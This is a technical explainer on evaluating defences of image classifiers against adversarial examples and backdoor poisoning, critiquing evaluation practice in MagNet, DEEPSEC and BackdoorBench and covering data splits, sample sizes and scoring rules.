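$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q),$$

which is zero if $P$ and $Q$ are identical. When one logit is far above the rest, both sets put nearly all the probability on one class and look the same. MagNet avoids this by dividing the logits by a temperature before applying softmax. With two logits of 20 and 0, the top probability is almost exactly 1, but at a temperature of 10 it is 0.88.

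If any detector rejects the image, MagNet does not classify it. Otherwise the reformer, which also uses an autoencoder, replaces $x$ with $ae(x)$, and the base classifier labels the result. When Meng raised the confidence setting $\kappa$ of the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the reformer corrected fewer images but the detectors rejected more. Combined performance dipped at intermediate values of $\kappa$ but stayed above 80% in these tests, where the attack targeted the undefended classifier.

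These defences also lower accuracy on clean images. With MagNet, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 version had three detectors, with false-alarm limits of 0.5%, 1% and 1%. Together they should reject at most about 2.5% of clean images, so the reformer probably caused at least 1.3 of the 3.8 percentage points lost.

MagNet can also pick its reformer at random from a set of eight autoencoders. Meng removed the detectors, because the Carlini-Wagner attack could handle only one network, and attacked the classifier through one autoencoder at a time. Accuracy was almost zero if MagNet then used the same autoencoder, above 90% if it used any other, and about 81% if it chose at random. The 81% is roughly the average of one score of zero and seven of about 92%. An attacker who knew all eight autoencoders could use EOT to search for an image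 that works against all of them, but this experiment didn't test that. Carlini and Wagner later published an attack on MagNet itself.

### Scoring a classifier that can refuse to answer

In ART, a tester can easily leave a detector out of the attack target. Unlike a transformation, a detector such as `BinaryInputDetector` (described in Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *detector evasion*) is separate from the classifier object, and its `detect` method returns its own decision for each image. PGD run on the classifier therefore uses no information from the detector unless the tester combines the two.

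Detectors also complicate scoring. Liu and colleagues define accuracy differently for clean and adversarial images, in line with Meng's definitions. A correct label counts as a success on both, but a rejection counts only on adversarial images. A detector that rejects everything therefore scores 0% on clean images and 100% on adversarial ones.

The second rule scores the system as 100% minus the share of images that it accepts and mislabels. This is reasonable if a rejection stops the attack, but less so where a rejection can cause harm. For example, a car that rejects an image of a stop sign may be no safer than one that misreads it.

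In the published STL10 results, MagNet scored 48.9% on clean images and 51.5% on Carlini-Wagner examples. These two figures don't show how many images it rejected or how many it mislabelled. A system could come close to both by rejecting about half of all images, clean or not, and mislabelling nearly every adversarial example it accepted. It could also come close by rejecting far fewer images and labelling many of the adversarial ones correctly. Only separate counts of correct, wrong and rejected images would distinguish these cases.

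A defence can score higher under attack than on clean images for reasons other than rejection. The adversarially trained networks can't reject images, but on MNIST and CIFAR-10 they also did slightly better on Carlini-Wagner examples than on clean images.

Other measures fill the gap. The false positive rate is the share of clean images that the detector rejects. Accuracy on accepted images is the share of correct labels among the images that the system does label. Here are invented results for one detector at two thresholds, and for one that rejects everything, on 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial images:

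| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold | Rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: correct / wrong / rejected | 900 / 80 / 20 | 700 / 30 / 270 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| Adversarial: correct / wrong / rejected | 300 / 200 / 500 | 150 / 50 / 800 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| Clean accuracy, rejection as error | 90% | 70% | 0% |
| Adversarial accuracy, rejection as success | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 27% | 100% |
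| Accuracy on accepted clean images | 91.8% | 95.9% | Undefined |
| Accuracy on accepted adversarial images | 60% | 75% | Undefined |

The strict threshold looks better on every measure except clean accuracy and the false positive rate. Accuracy on accepted images can mislead on its own, because a system can raise it by labelling only the easiest images. HEART drops detected images from its evaluation and displays a robust accuracy of 1 if the detector catches all the adversarial ones, so the useless detector in the last column would also get a 1.

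A fair comparison sets every detector to the same false positive rate, say 1% of clean images, and reports how many clean and attacked images are classified correctly, classified wrongly or rejected. The interface in MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.detectors.detector* supports this, since its `fit` method chooses the threshold from a false positive rate on clean images. If a defence has several detectors, the limit should apply to their combined rate. Classifiers without a detector could be included by having them reject the same share of clean images, starting with those that have the lowest top probability.

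When attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can lead a defence to reject more clean images than adversarial ones. If one in every 1,000 uploads to a photo site is adversarial, the loose threshold above would produce 500 correct rejections and 19,980 false ones per million uploads.

Detection results can also be too good to believe. Suppose a system accepts every clean image and rejects every mislabelled image within $\varepsilon$ of one. It would then be possible to build a classifier that never rejects an image and withstands changes of up to $\varepsilon/2$. This classifier would search everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of its input for an image that the system accepts, and return the system's label for that image. The search always succeeds because the clean original is within range. Any image it finds is within $\varepsilon$ of the original, so the label is right.

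The search would take far too long to be practical, but it links claims about detection to claims about robust classification. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) applied this kind of reduction to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed at the time.

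## Which images each module may see: training, validation and test splits

If a tester sets a detector's threshold on 1,000 clean images and then measures the false positive rate on the same images, the result will match the intended rate almost exactly, but new images may give a different rate. The same problem affects every module trained or tuned on images, so a test-bed needs a rule about which images each module may use.

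Liu and colleagues use training images to fit ManiGen's autoencoder, the classifier and the defence. They use test images as starting points for the attack and to score the defence. They drew both sets at random, with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images for MNIST, 50,000 and 10,000 for CIFAR-10, and 5,000 and 1,000 for STL10.

MNIST and CIFAR-10 come with official splits of these sizes. Drawing a new split does no harm if the tester trains every network on it. But if someone added a downloaded CIFAR-10 network to this test-bed, it would already have been trained on about five-sixths of the new test set.

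### Why an attack may optimise on a test image

It may seem odd that the attack can work on the test images when the defence can't. The reason is in the definition of robust accuracy. For $N$ test images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the quantity that testers would like to know is

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \min_{\|x'-x_i\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[C(x') = y_i\big].$$

The term for an image is 1 only if the classifier labels every permitted version of it correctly. An attack tries to make the term 0 by finding a permitted version that the classifier mislabels, so it has to search around the test image itself. A real attacker would also have the image and know what it shows.

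The tester may tune an attack on the test images, because an adversarial example within the budget proves that the classifier fails on that input, however many settings were tried before finding it. A poorly tuned attack misses some of these failures, so the measured robust accuracy is too high. The tester can therefore run an attack with several step sizes and count an image as robust only if every run fails. However, a comparison between two attacks is unfair if one was tuned on the test images and the other runs at its default settings.

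A defence's settings must be fixed before it is run on the test images. If its designers try 20 thresholds on those images and report the best result, part of the score is luck that won't carry over to new images. The defence may still run computations on a test image, as MagNet's reformer does, because it would do the same in real use. But it can't be given the correct label or a flag showing whether the image is adversarial.

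Validation images are a third group, which the tester sets aside for choosing settings. With all three groups, the rules look like this:

| Module | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Compute the mean and standard deviation | Apply them | Apply them |
| Base classifier | Fit the weights | Choose settings and when to stop | Score only |
| Adversarial training | Fit the weights on attacked images | Choose when to stop, using attacked images | Score only |
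| Detector | Fit its autoencoder or network | Set the threshold | Score only |
| Attack on single images | Fit any helper network, if the threat model allows it | Choose default settings | Search around each image, using its label |
| Universal perturbation | Fit the perturbation | Choose its settings | Add the finished perturbation |

Liu and colleagues describe no validation images, although MagNet needs some to set its thresholds. Training images are a poor substitute because MagNet's autoencoder has learned to reproduce them, which makes their reconstruction errors smaller than those of new images. A threshold that rejects 1% of training images will probably reject more than 1% of clean test images.

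Some experiments need a fourth split for the attacker. AdversariaLib, for example, trains its surrogates on separate data, which Corona and colleagues say should ideally come from the same distribution as the target's training set. ManiGen's autoencoder uses the classifier's own training images, which an outside attacker may not have. A stricter test would divide those images between the classifier and the attacker.

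### Universal perturbations need two sets of images

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a classifier when added to almost any image. The attacker computes it once from a collection of images and can then use it on images outside that collection. Attacks may usually optimise on the test images, but that permission doesn't apply here because a universal perturbation is claimed to work on images that weren't used to compute it.

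Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, build the pattern $v$ step by step:

1. Start with $v = 0$ and take the first image $x_i$ from the fitting set.
2. If $x_i + v$ still gets the same label as $x_i$, find the smallest extra change that gives it a different label, and add that change to $v$.
3. Project $v$ back into the perturbation budget and go on to the next image.
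4. Repeat the whole pass until $v$ changes the labels of a chosen share of the fitting set.

The success rate on the fitting set overstates how well the pattern works on other images, because the last step ends the search only when that rate is high enough. If the set held a single image, the pattern would be an ordinary adversarial example with a success rate of 100%, and it might not change the classification of any other image.

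Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fitted their patterns on 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class, and scored them on all 50,000 validation images. ImageNet's validation images normally serve as test images, because the labels of the official test set are not public. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 10 levels out of 255, these shares of images changed label:

| Network | Fitting images | Validation images |
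|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% |

The gap is at most 1.9 points, so these patterns hardly overfitted. The figures count every changed label, even if the original was wrong, so they are not quite attack success rates.

Keeping the fitting and validation images separate matters more when the fitting set is smaller. With 500 fitting images, fewer than one per class, the pattern for GoogLeNet still fooled the network on more than 30% of the validation images. That rate is high for so few images, but much lower than the 78.9% reached with the larger set. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) also varies the number of training images and scores each pattern on the whole validation set.

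An attack can be fitted on images from the same official split as the test images if the two groups don't overlap. *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020) fits its pattern on between 32 and 256 images from ImageNet's validation set and tests it on 10,000 others. It reports that 32 images are enough to fool a classifier on more than half of the 10,000, using only predicted labels. The $L_2$ distance was just under 4,000 on the 0 to 255 scale, about the same as shifting every value in a 224 × 224 image by ten levels.

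A defence trained on universal perturbations also needs to be tested on new ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F further on images altered with a pool of ten patterns, then computed a new pattern against the retrained network. The new pattern changed 76.2% of labels, compared with 93.7% before the retraining. Testing with only the original ten patterns would have measured only how well the network resisted them.

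### Detectors trained on the attack that tests them

Even when the training, validation and test images are kept separate, a detector can be tested against an attack it saw in training. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small detector network to an inner layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier. They trained both networks on 45,000 of the training images, used the other 5,000 for validation, and kept the test images separate. They made one adversarial version of each of the 45,000 images with a chosen attack, so the detector learned from 90,000 images, half of them adversarial.

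This design keeps test images out of training. But if the same attack generates the adversarial images for both training and testing, the result shows only that the detector recognises that attack on new photographs. To learn how well it detects an unfamiliar attack, the tester has to split the attacks as well as the images. Metzen and colleagues tested detectors on attacks not used in training and found that the detectors generalised to similar and weaker ones.

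*Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) reports almost the opposite for its own detectors. Within one attack algorithm, a detector typically generalised only to attacks stronger than those it was trained on. The two papers may use "weaker" differently, since it can describe a cruder method or smaller changes to the image. Either way, a result for one pair of attacks is weak evidence about another pair, so a fair report has a table with training attacks in rows and test attacks in columns.

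Part of the failure in the 2021 paper came from the threshold. The detector was trained on FGSM examples and tested on a weak version of PGD. It gave adversarial images higher scores than clean ones, but nearly all the scores were far below its threshold of 0.5, so it classified the adversarial images as clean. A threshold of 0.001 would have given over 99% accuracy.

The diagnosis is useful, but the 99% isn't a fair test result, because the 0.001 threshold comes from looking at the test scores. A designer could have found a similar value without them by fixing the false positive rate on clean validation images, as with MagNet. Since 0.001 separated the two groups so well, almost all clean images must have scored below it, and a 1% false positive rate would probably have given a threshold far below 0.5.

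### Early stopping chosen on test images

In adversarial training, it is easy to overlook the choice of when to stop. More rounds of ordinary training usually help or at least do no harm. But in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that after a certain point in adversarial training, the network keeps getting more robust on its training images while becoming less robust on new ones. They call this robust overfitting.

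They saved the network's weights at intervals during training and attacked each saved version, or checkpoint, with PGD under $L_\infty$. These are their robust accuracies on test images, converted from error rates:

| Dataset | Budget | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
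| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The CIFAR-10 network performed best shortly after round 100, when the training schedule first reduced the size of the weight updates. Smoother schedules only made performance rise and fall more gradually, and their best checkpoints were worse.

A difference of 8 points is enough to make one defence look much better than another. TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy, had a published robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, which many researchers regarded as a substantial improvement over plain PGD training. That figure came from an early checkpoint with the best result on the test set. When Rice and colleagues reran TRADES, robust accuracy was 55.9% at the best checkpoint but 49.4% at the end of training. They then applied the same early stopping to plain PGD training, using the same architecture and 20-step attack,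 and got 57.7%, so the apparent advantage of TRADES came mostly from stopping early.

Choosing the checkpoint on test images is a separate mistake, and in this case a much smaller one. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images to choose a checkpoint for a smaller network. That checkpoint had a robust accuracy of 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. Choosing on test images therefore raised the reported accuracy by only 0.2 points, while stopping early raised it by several. The increase could be larger with only a few hundred test images, because chance then has more influence on which checkpoint scores highest.

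Holding out 1,000 images also takes little extra compute, because training already attacks the other 49,000 in every round. Attacking the validation images with the same number of steps adds only about 2% to the attack's computation. The validation attack has to be reasonably strong, though. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples would have looked excellent if they had validated it with FGSM alone.

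### Near-duplicates and extra training data

Even a correct split can leak test data into training if the dataset contains the same scene twice. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, used a neural network to find the most similar training image for each CIFAR test image, then inspected the closest pairs by eye. In CIFAR-10, 286 of the 10,000 test images had a duplicate in the training set. Most were the same photograph with a different crop, colour or scale, and none were exact copies, so a search for identical files would have missed them. Another 39 had duplicates within the test set. In CIFAR-100, about 10% of the test images had duplicates in either set.

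ResNet-110 made no errors on the CIFAR-10 test images that have duplicates in the training set, but misclassified 5.3% of the full test set. Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new photographs and named the result ciFAIR. With the new images, the error rates of six networks rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The ranking hardly changed, though two networks that had been 0.01 points apart on CIFAR-10 swapped places.

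These results are for clean images, but the effect on robust accuracy could be larger. Suppose an adversarially trained network is robust on 50% of new images and on all 286 near-copies of training images, which make up 2.86% of the test set. Its measured robust accuracy would be 0.9714 × 50% + 2.86%, or 51.4%. Robust overfitting makes such a gap between near-copies and new images more likely, since long training increases robustness on the training images while reducing it on others. The gain of 1.4 points is small compared with the 8 points from early stopping, but two defences may differ by less than 1.4 points.

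Other datasets have the same problem. *Training on test data* (2019) removed 5.98% of the test images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, because they were too similar to training images. The accuracy of four simple classifiers fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points.

Extra training images can also bring test images into the training set. Rice and colleagues trained a network with 500,000 extra images, labelled by another classifier, from Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million pictures from the web. The best checkpoint had a robust accuracy of 59.8%, compared with 53.3% without the extra images. This was the only remedy they tried that clearly improved on early stopping alone. However, the 59.8% again comes from the checkpoint that scored best on the test set, and robust accuracy varied widely between checkpoints.

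CIFAR-10 came from Tiny Images, so anyone who adds training data from Tiny Images has to remove near-copies of the test images first. This step is still necessary with ciFAIR, because its replacement photographs also came from Tiny Images. Even if none of the added images duplicate test images, a defence trained with 500,000 extra images should be compared with a baseline trained with the same images, so that gains from the extra data are not credited to the defence.

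Generated training images need a similar check, because a generative network trained on the test images may produce pictures that contain parts of them. The training data of a pre-trained network may also include test images. Liu and colleagues built their STL10 classifier from VGG16, which was trained on ImageNet, the source of STL10's photographs. VGG16 may therefore have been trained on some of the photographs later used to test the classifier.

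### The same percentage of different images

A tester also has to decide which test images to attack. Many leave out images that the classifier already gets wrong, which is reasonable but means that the success rate covers only correctly classified images. If a classifier has clean accuracy $A$ and the attack succeeds on a share $s$ of the correctly classified images, robust accuracy is $A(1-s)$. A classifier with 90% clean accuracy and a 50% attack success rate therefore has 45% robust accuracy. One with 80% clean accuracy and a 45% attack success rate has 44%, so it is slightly less robust despite its lower attack success rate.

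The problem is worse when the attack itself determines which images count. DEEPSEC, the flawed test-bed mentioned earlier, tested defences only on examples that had already fooled its undefended network. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, gives an example with two attacks on an adversarially trained network. One attack takes a single step towards the class that the network considers least likely, and the other repeats this step several times. The repeated version is known to be much stronger, but DEEPSEC's figures suggest the reverse:

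| Attack | Starting images | Examples shown to the defended network | Reported success rate | Number of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 1,000 | 134 | 39% | About 52 |
| Repeated steps | 1,000 | 1,000 | 16.3% | 163 |

The single-step attack fooled the undefended network on only 134 images, probably the easiest ones. The repeated attack fooled it on all 1,000, so its success rate includes the difficult images too. If the other 866 images count as failures for the single-step attack, it succeeds against the defended network 5.2% of the time and the repeated attack 16.3%, about three times as often. A few of the 866 might have fooled the defended network, but DEEPSEC did not test them on it. Choosing the images before running any attack, and using the same ones for every attack, would make the success rates comparable.

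### How much 384 images can show

Liu and colleagues scored every combination of attack and defence on 384 randomly chosen images per dataset. If a system's true accuracy is $p$, the accuracy on $n$ random images has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and about 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of $p$. For $n = 384$ and $p = 0.5$, the standard error is 2.6 points, so the margin is 5.0 points either way. For $p = 0.9$ it is 3.0 points. The number 384 is also what the standard survey formula gives for a 5-point margin, though it could simply be three batches of 128.

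Many of the differences Liu and colleagues found are far larger than this. One of the smaller ones is on STL10, where the adversarially trained network scored 62% on Carlini-Wagner examples and 58.5% on ManiGen examples. If the two results came from separate samples, the margin of error for their difference would be about 7 points, twice the observed difference.

However, both attacks started from the same 384 images, which allows a more precise comparison. Images on which both attacks succeed or both fail don't affect the difference. Let $b$ be the number of images on which only ManiGen succeeds and $c$ the number on which only Carlini-Wagner does. The difference is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is about $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. A gap of 3.5 points means that $b-c$ is about 13. If the attacks disagree on 40 images, the standard error is 1.6 points and the gap is just large enough to be convincing.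 If they disagree on 100, it is 2.6 points and the gap could easily be chance. The number of disagreements can't be worked out from the published percentages, so a test-bed should save the result for each image.

Estimating a single model's accuracy when it is near 50%, with a margin of error of 1 percentage point, requires about 9,600 images, almost the whole CIFAR-10 test set. With the 100 videos in VCR-Bench, the margin is almost 10 points.

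The formula covers only the choice of images. Networks also differ between training runs, and some attacks give different results each time. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's own FGSM code 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If each run used 1,000 images, the choice of images alone would give a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. Corona and colleagues explain that AdversariaLib can repeat a whole experiment on several random pairs of training and test sets, so its results include the variation from training. This is practical for small classifiers but takes a lot of compute for adversarially trained networks.

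### Poisoning: when the attacker alters the training images

All these rules assume that the training images are trustworthy. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters some of them before training, commonly to create a backdoor. To do this, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch in one corner, to some training images and usually changes their labels to a target class. The trained network classifies clean images normally but assigns images with the trigger to the target class.

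*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a modular test-bed for backdoor attacks, with 20 attacks and 32 defences. The attack module comes before training and outputs either a poisoned dataset or, if the attacker controls training, a finished network with a backdoor. The main experiments poison between 0.1% and 10% of the training images, or 50 to 5,000 images for CIFAR-10.

The test set has a clean version, which measures ordinary accuracy, and a version with triggers. On the triggered images, the attack success rate is the share assigned to the target class, and robust accuracy is the share that still get their original label. This robust accuracy isn't comparable with the figures for PGD, because it involves no search for the worst change to each image. Wu and colleagues note that attack success rate and robust accuracy can't add up to more than 1. That holds only if the tester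 leaves out images that already belong to the target class, because assigning one of them to that class would count as both a successful attack and a correct label.

Many of the defences need a small set of images that the defender knows to be clean. Several retrain the network on 5% of the training data, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Needing a clean set adds another split and a strong assumption, since a defender who could reliably pick out clean images might not need the defence.

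The network's earlier training on these images also affects how well the defence works. Wu and colleagues compared two poisoning ratios for an attack that keeps all labels correct. With 5% poisoned images, the network classified 99% of the clean subset correctly before the defence, so retraining on that subset changed it very little and the backdoor mostly survived. With 10% poisoned images, it classified 92% correctly, and retraining weakened the backdoor considerably.

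Wu and colleagues conclude that heavier poisoning can be easier to remove because it makes the network fit clean images less well. The reason may be simpler in this case. An attack that keeps labels correct can poison only images of the target class, and each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, or 10% of the training set. Poisoning 10% of the training set would therefore leave no clean images of the target class to train on, which could account for most of the drop from 99% to 92%.

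The choice of images to poison also affects the results. Most experiments pick them at random, and Wu and colleagues say that success rates often vary widely when an attack is repeated. When they compared four ways of choosing the images, the method mattered at a poisoning ratio of 1% but made little difference at 10%. A tester who studies low poisoning ratios should therefore repeat the experiment with several random selections.

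The trigger at test time can differ from the one used in training. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with a patch in the top left corner also responded to one in the top right, but not to one in either bottom corner. For attacks that blend a faint pattern into the whole image, a stronger pattern at test time generally raised the success rate. An attacker could hide a faint trigger in the training images and use a stronger one later, so a defence that passes a test with identical triggers may still fail against this attacker.

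## Replaying old attacks against new defences

A defence against ordinary adversarial examples also gets an easy test if the attack finished before the defence was added. *DEEPSEC* (Ling, Ji and colleagues, 2019), the test-bed with the misleading success rates described earlier, tested its defences this way on a large scale. It combined 16 attacks and 13 defences in one pipeline, with independent modules for each, and appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main computer security conferences.

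### Sixteen attacks, one target

DEEPSEC runs in four steps, and each saves its output for the next:

1. Train an undefended "raw" model and pick clean images at random (1,000 for CIFAR-10).
2. Run every attack on the raw model and save the adversarial examples.
3. Apply every defence to the raw model and save the resulting defended models.
4. Show the saved examples to the saved defended models and record the accuracy.

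The attacks finish in step 2, before the defended models exist. The raw model is therefore the only possible target, so a user who follows the steps never has to choose one.

Three of the 13 defences are detectors, which DEEPSEC scores separately. Pairing the other ten, which label every image, with 16 attacks gives 160 combinations, but each attack runs only once. Attacking every defended model directly would take 160 runs, some much slower because each step would have to pass through the defence.

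DEEPSEC replays only examples that fooled the raw model, so the raw model's own accuracy on them is 0%. Any network that makes different mistakes from the raw model will score higher, with or without a defence. On average, the ten defended models labelled 58.4% of the replayed CIFAR-10 examples correctly. Ling and colleagues concluded that all the defences were more or less effective, but comparing 58.4% with 0% doesn't show how much the defences helped.

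### What an undefended network scores on the same examples

DEEPSEC's tables let readers check how much of the benefit comes from this selection. They include an undefended network retrained from a new random start. It labelled 86.9% of the replayed DeepFool examples correctly, compared with an average of 85.7% for the ten defences.

DeepFool looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the boundary between two classes, so the altered images end up barely on the wrong side. Retraining the network with a different random seed shifts the boundary slightly, which puts most of them back on the right side. Retraining therefore protects against replayed DeepFool examples slightly better than the average defence does. An attacker who ran DeepFool on the retrained network would presumably fool it as easily as the original.

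By contrast, the retrained network labelled only 1.8% of the PGD examples correctly, while a network with naive adversarial training, an early and weak form of the method, scored 81.9%. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so its examples can end up well past the decision boundary, where a second undefended network is wrong too. Chance differences between training runs can't explain a gap of 80 points, so the adversarial training must have changed how the network responds to these examples.

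It's still unclear whether the training removed the weaknesses or only moved them. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network learned to handle images altered by FGSM, but PGD defeated it completely. The retrained network is a good control for detecting a defence that does nothing, but outperforming it doesn't prove that a defence works.

A replay table could report the gain over this control. If $A_{\text{replay}}(a,d)$ is the accuracy of defence $d$ on replayed examples from attack $a$, the gain is

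$$G(a,d) = A_{\text{replay}}(a,d) - A_{\text{replay}}(a,\text{retrained}).$$

The average gain is −1.2 points for DeepFool and +80.1 for PGD with naive adversarial training. The control requires one ordinary training run, or a few if the tester wants to know how much it varies.

### Carlini's objection to oblivious attacks

In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, Carlini (2019) first objects that the attacks are oblivious, meaning that they take no account of the defence. Ling and colleagues described their tests as non-adaptive and white-box. A non-adaptive white-box attack may leave its algorithm unchanged, but it must run with direct access to the defended model. DEEPSEC's attacks had full access to the raw model but none to the defended ones, so against the defended models they were black-box attacks that made no queries and relied entirely on transfer.

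Carlini compares this with testing the cipher RC2 with the exact mathematical pattern that breaks another cipher, DES. If the attack fails, nobody learns how strong RC2 is. An unfinished draft by Carlini makes another comparison, with the order in which computers store the bytes of a number. Computers put either the least or the most significant byte first. Existing malware would not run on a "middle-endian" computer that put the least significant byte in the middle, but the computer would be no more secure, because attackers would only have to rewrite their programs.

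Both comparisons are a little too strong. Malware for the wrong computer fails completely, whereas adversarial examples often transfer, and the ten defended models still misclassified 41.6% of DEEPSEC's on average. The draft says the results are useful as measurements of transfer. But the comparison with the middle-endian computer fits the DeepFool column almost perfectly, since retraining broke those examples without making the network any safer.

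### Averages, minimums and the worst case for each image

Even with the right attack target, DEEPSEC's averages would be a poor measure of security, because an attacker can pick the attack that works best against a particular defence. Carlini points out that Ling and colleagues highlighted naive adversarial training on CIFAR-10 because it had the highest average accuracy. Direct attacks had already shown it to be weaker than the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues under every distance measured.

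A measured accuracy can only overstate robustness. Robust accuracy, as defined earlier, covers every permitted version of an image, and an attack $a$ supplies only one, $x_a$. For that image,

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[C(x')=y\big] \;\le\; \mathbf{1}\big[C(x_a)=y\big].$$

If the classifier gets $x_a$ wrong, both sides are 0. If it gets $x_a$ right, the right side is 1, but the left side may still be 0 because the classifier gets wrong some other version that the attack never found. Averaging over all images gives the same inequality for robust accuracy, so every attack gives an upper bound on it, as do replayed examples that are within the budget. The 86.0%, 64.2% and 50.0% that Mądry and colleagues measured for one hardened network are all upper bounds on the same robust accuracy, and the 50.0% makes the other two redundant.

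Using the lowest accuracy under any attack is better than using the average, but it can still be far too high. Suppose a classifier labels ten clean images correctly, and two attacks with the same budget fool it on different ones:

| Images | After attack A | After attack B | After the better attack for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| 4, 5, 6 | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
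| 7, 8, 9, 10 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 40% |

Suppose two attacks each leave a classifier with 70% accuracy on the same ten images, and each fools it on different images. The average and the minimum are both 70%, but together the attacks have found permitted changes that fool the classifier on six images, so its robust accuracy is at most 40%. Adding a third attack that fools the classifier on no images would raise the average to 80%, while the minimum would stay at 70% and the per-image figure at 40%. A test-bed that reports averages therefore makes defences look stronger whenever someone contributes a weak attack.

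If attack $a$ succeeds on a share $s_a$ of the test images, counting images that the classifier already got wrong, the per-image worst case $W$ has these limits:

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1-\sum_a s_a\Big) \;\le\; W \;\le\; 1-\max_a s_a$$

$W$ reaches its upper limit when the best attack fools the classifier on every image where another attack does, and its lower limit when no two attacks fool the classifier on the same image. In the example, $s_A = s_B = 0.3$, so $W$ is between 40% and 70%. Published percentages alone can't narrow this range. To narrow it, the tester needs each attack's result on each image, and all the attacks must start from the same images.

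DEEPSEC makes it impossible to compare most pairs of attacks, because it scores each one on its own set of successful examples. Carlini adds in his draft that the column of averages even makes FGSM, a single-step attack, look like the best one.

### One number from several threat models

The attacks also have to share a threat model, or the combined figure has no clear meaning. DEEPSEC averages results over attacks that limit different distances. Carlini explains that an average of 60% would describe an attacker who first picks a distance at random, with a 50% chance of $L_\infty$, 45% of $L_2$ and 5% of $L_0$, then randomly picks one of the attacks designed for it, and fails 60% of the time. Nobody attacks a system this way, and the weights depend only on which attacks the library contains, so adding more $L_0$ attacks would change the score of every defence.

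Some of the budgets are also too large. On CIFAR-10, Ling and colleagues used $L_\infty$ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, about three and six times the usual 8/255. Other experiments used budgets as high as 0.6. At 0.6, an attacker can set any pixel to any value between 0.4 and 0.6, because a black pixel can rise to 0.6 and a white one can drop to 0.4. The attacker can therefore replace a cat with a low-contrast picture of a ship, for which "ship" is the correct label.

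Testing a defence with larger perturbations than it was designed for is unfair. PGD training on CIFAR-10 was meant to withstand $L_\infty$ changes of up to 0.031, but DEEPSEC also tested it against attacks that limit other distances. Tests outside the intended threat model can be useful, since real attackers may not stay within it. Carlini asks only that testers say when they are running such tests.

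DEEPSEC reported that, on MNIST, an attacker with a budget of 0.6 succeeded less often than one with a budget of 0.2. This should have raised suspicion, because everything permitted at 0.2 is also permitted at 0.6, so a proper search can't do worse with the larger budget. Carlini's draft attributes the result to the use of FGSM, which always moves by the full budget and never tries a smaller change.

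The draft also criticises how Ling and colleagues compared detectors. They adjusted the detectors' settings separately for each attack to bring the false positive rates to a similar level, but a real defender has to choose a threshold before knowing which attack will come. Even after this adjustment, the false positive rates ranged from 1.5% to 9.0%, so the detection rates aren't comparable. This criticism is valid, although it is missing from the published critique.

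### Faulty attacks, a faulty defence and missing error bars

DEEPSEC reports that FGSM at ε = 0.3 fooled the undefended MNIST model on 30.4% of images. Carlini wrote a new version of FGSM and reached 66% on the same model.

The draft describes an earlier version of this check. DEEPSEC uses PyTorch and CleverHans used TensorFlow, so Carlini copied the weights of DEEPSEC's network into TensorFlow. The two copies gave the same prediction, with the same confidence, on every training and test image. FGSM from CleverHans then had a 61% success rate on the TensorFlow copy. Carlini saved those examples and replayed them on DEEPSEC's original network, which also got 61% wrong. Replaying them was sensible here because the question was whether two copies of one network behave the same.

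FGSM was not the only weak attack:

| Attack on MNIST | DEEPSEC's success rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66% with a new implementation, on the same network |
| JSMA (changes only a few pixels) | 76% | 95% with the CleverHans version, on the same network |
| BIM (FGSM in repeated small steps) | 75.6% | 100% in earlier work |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100% in earlier work |

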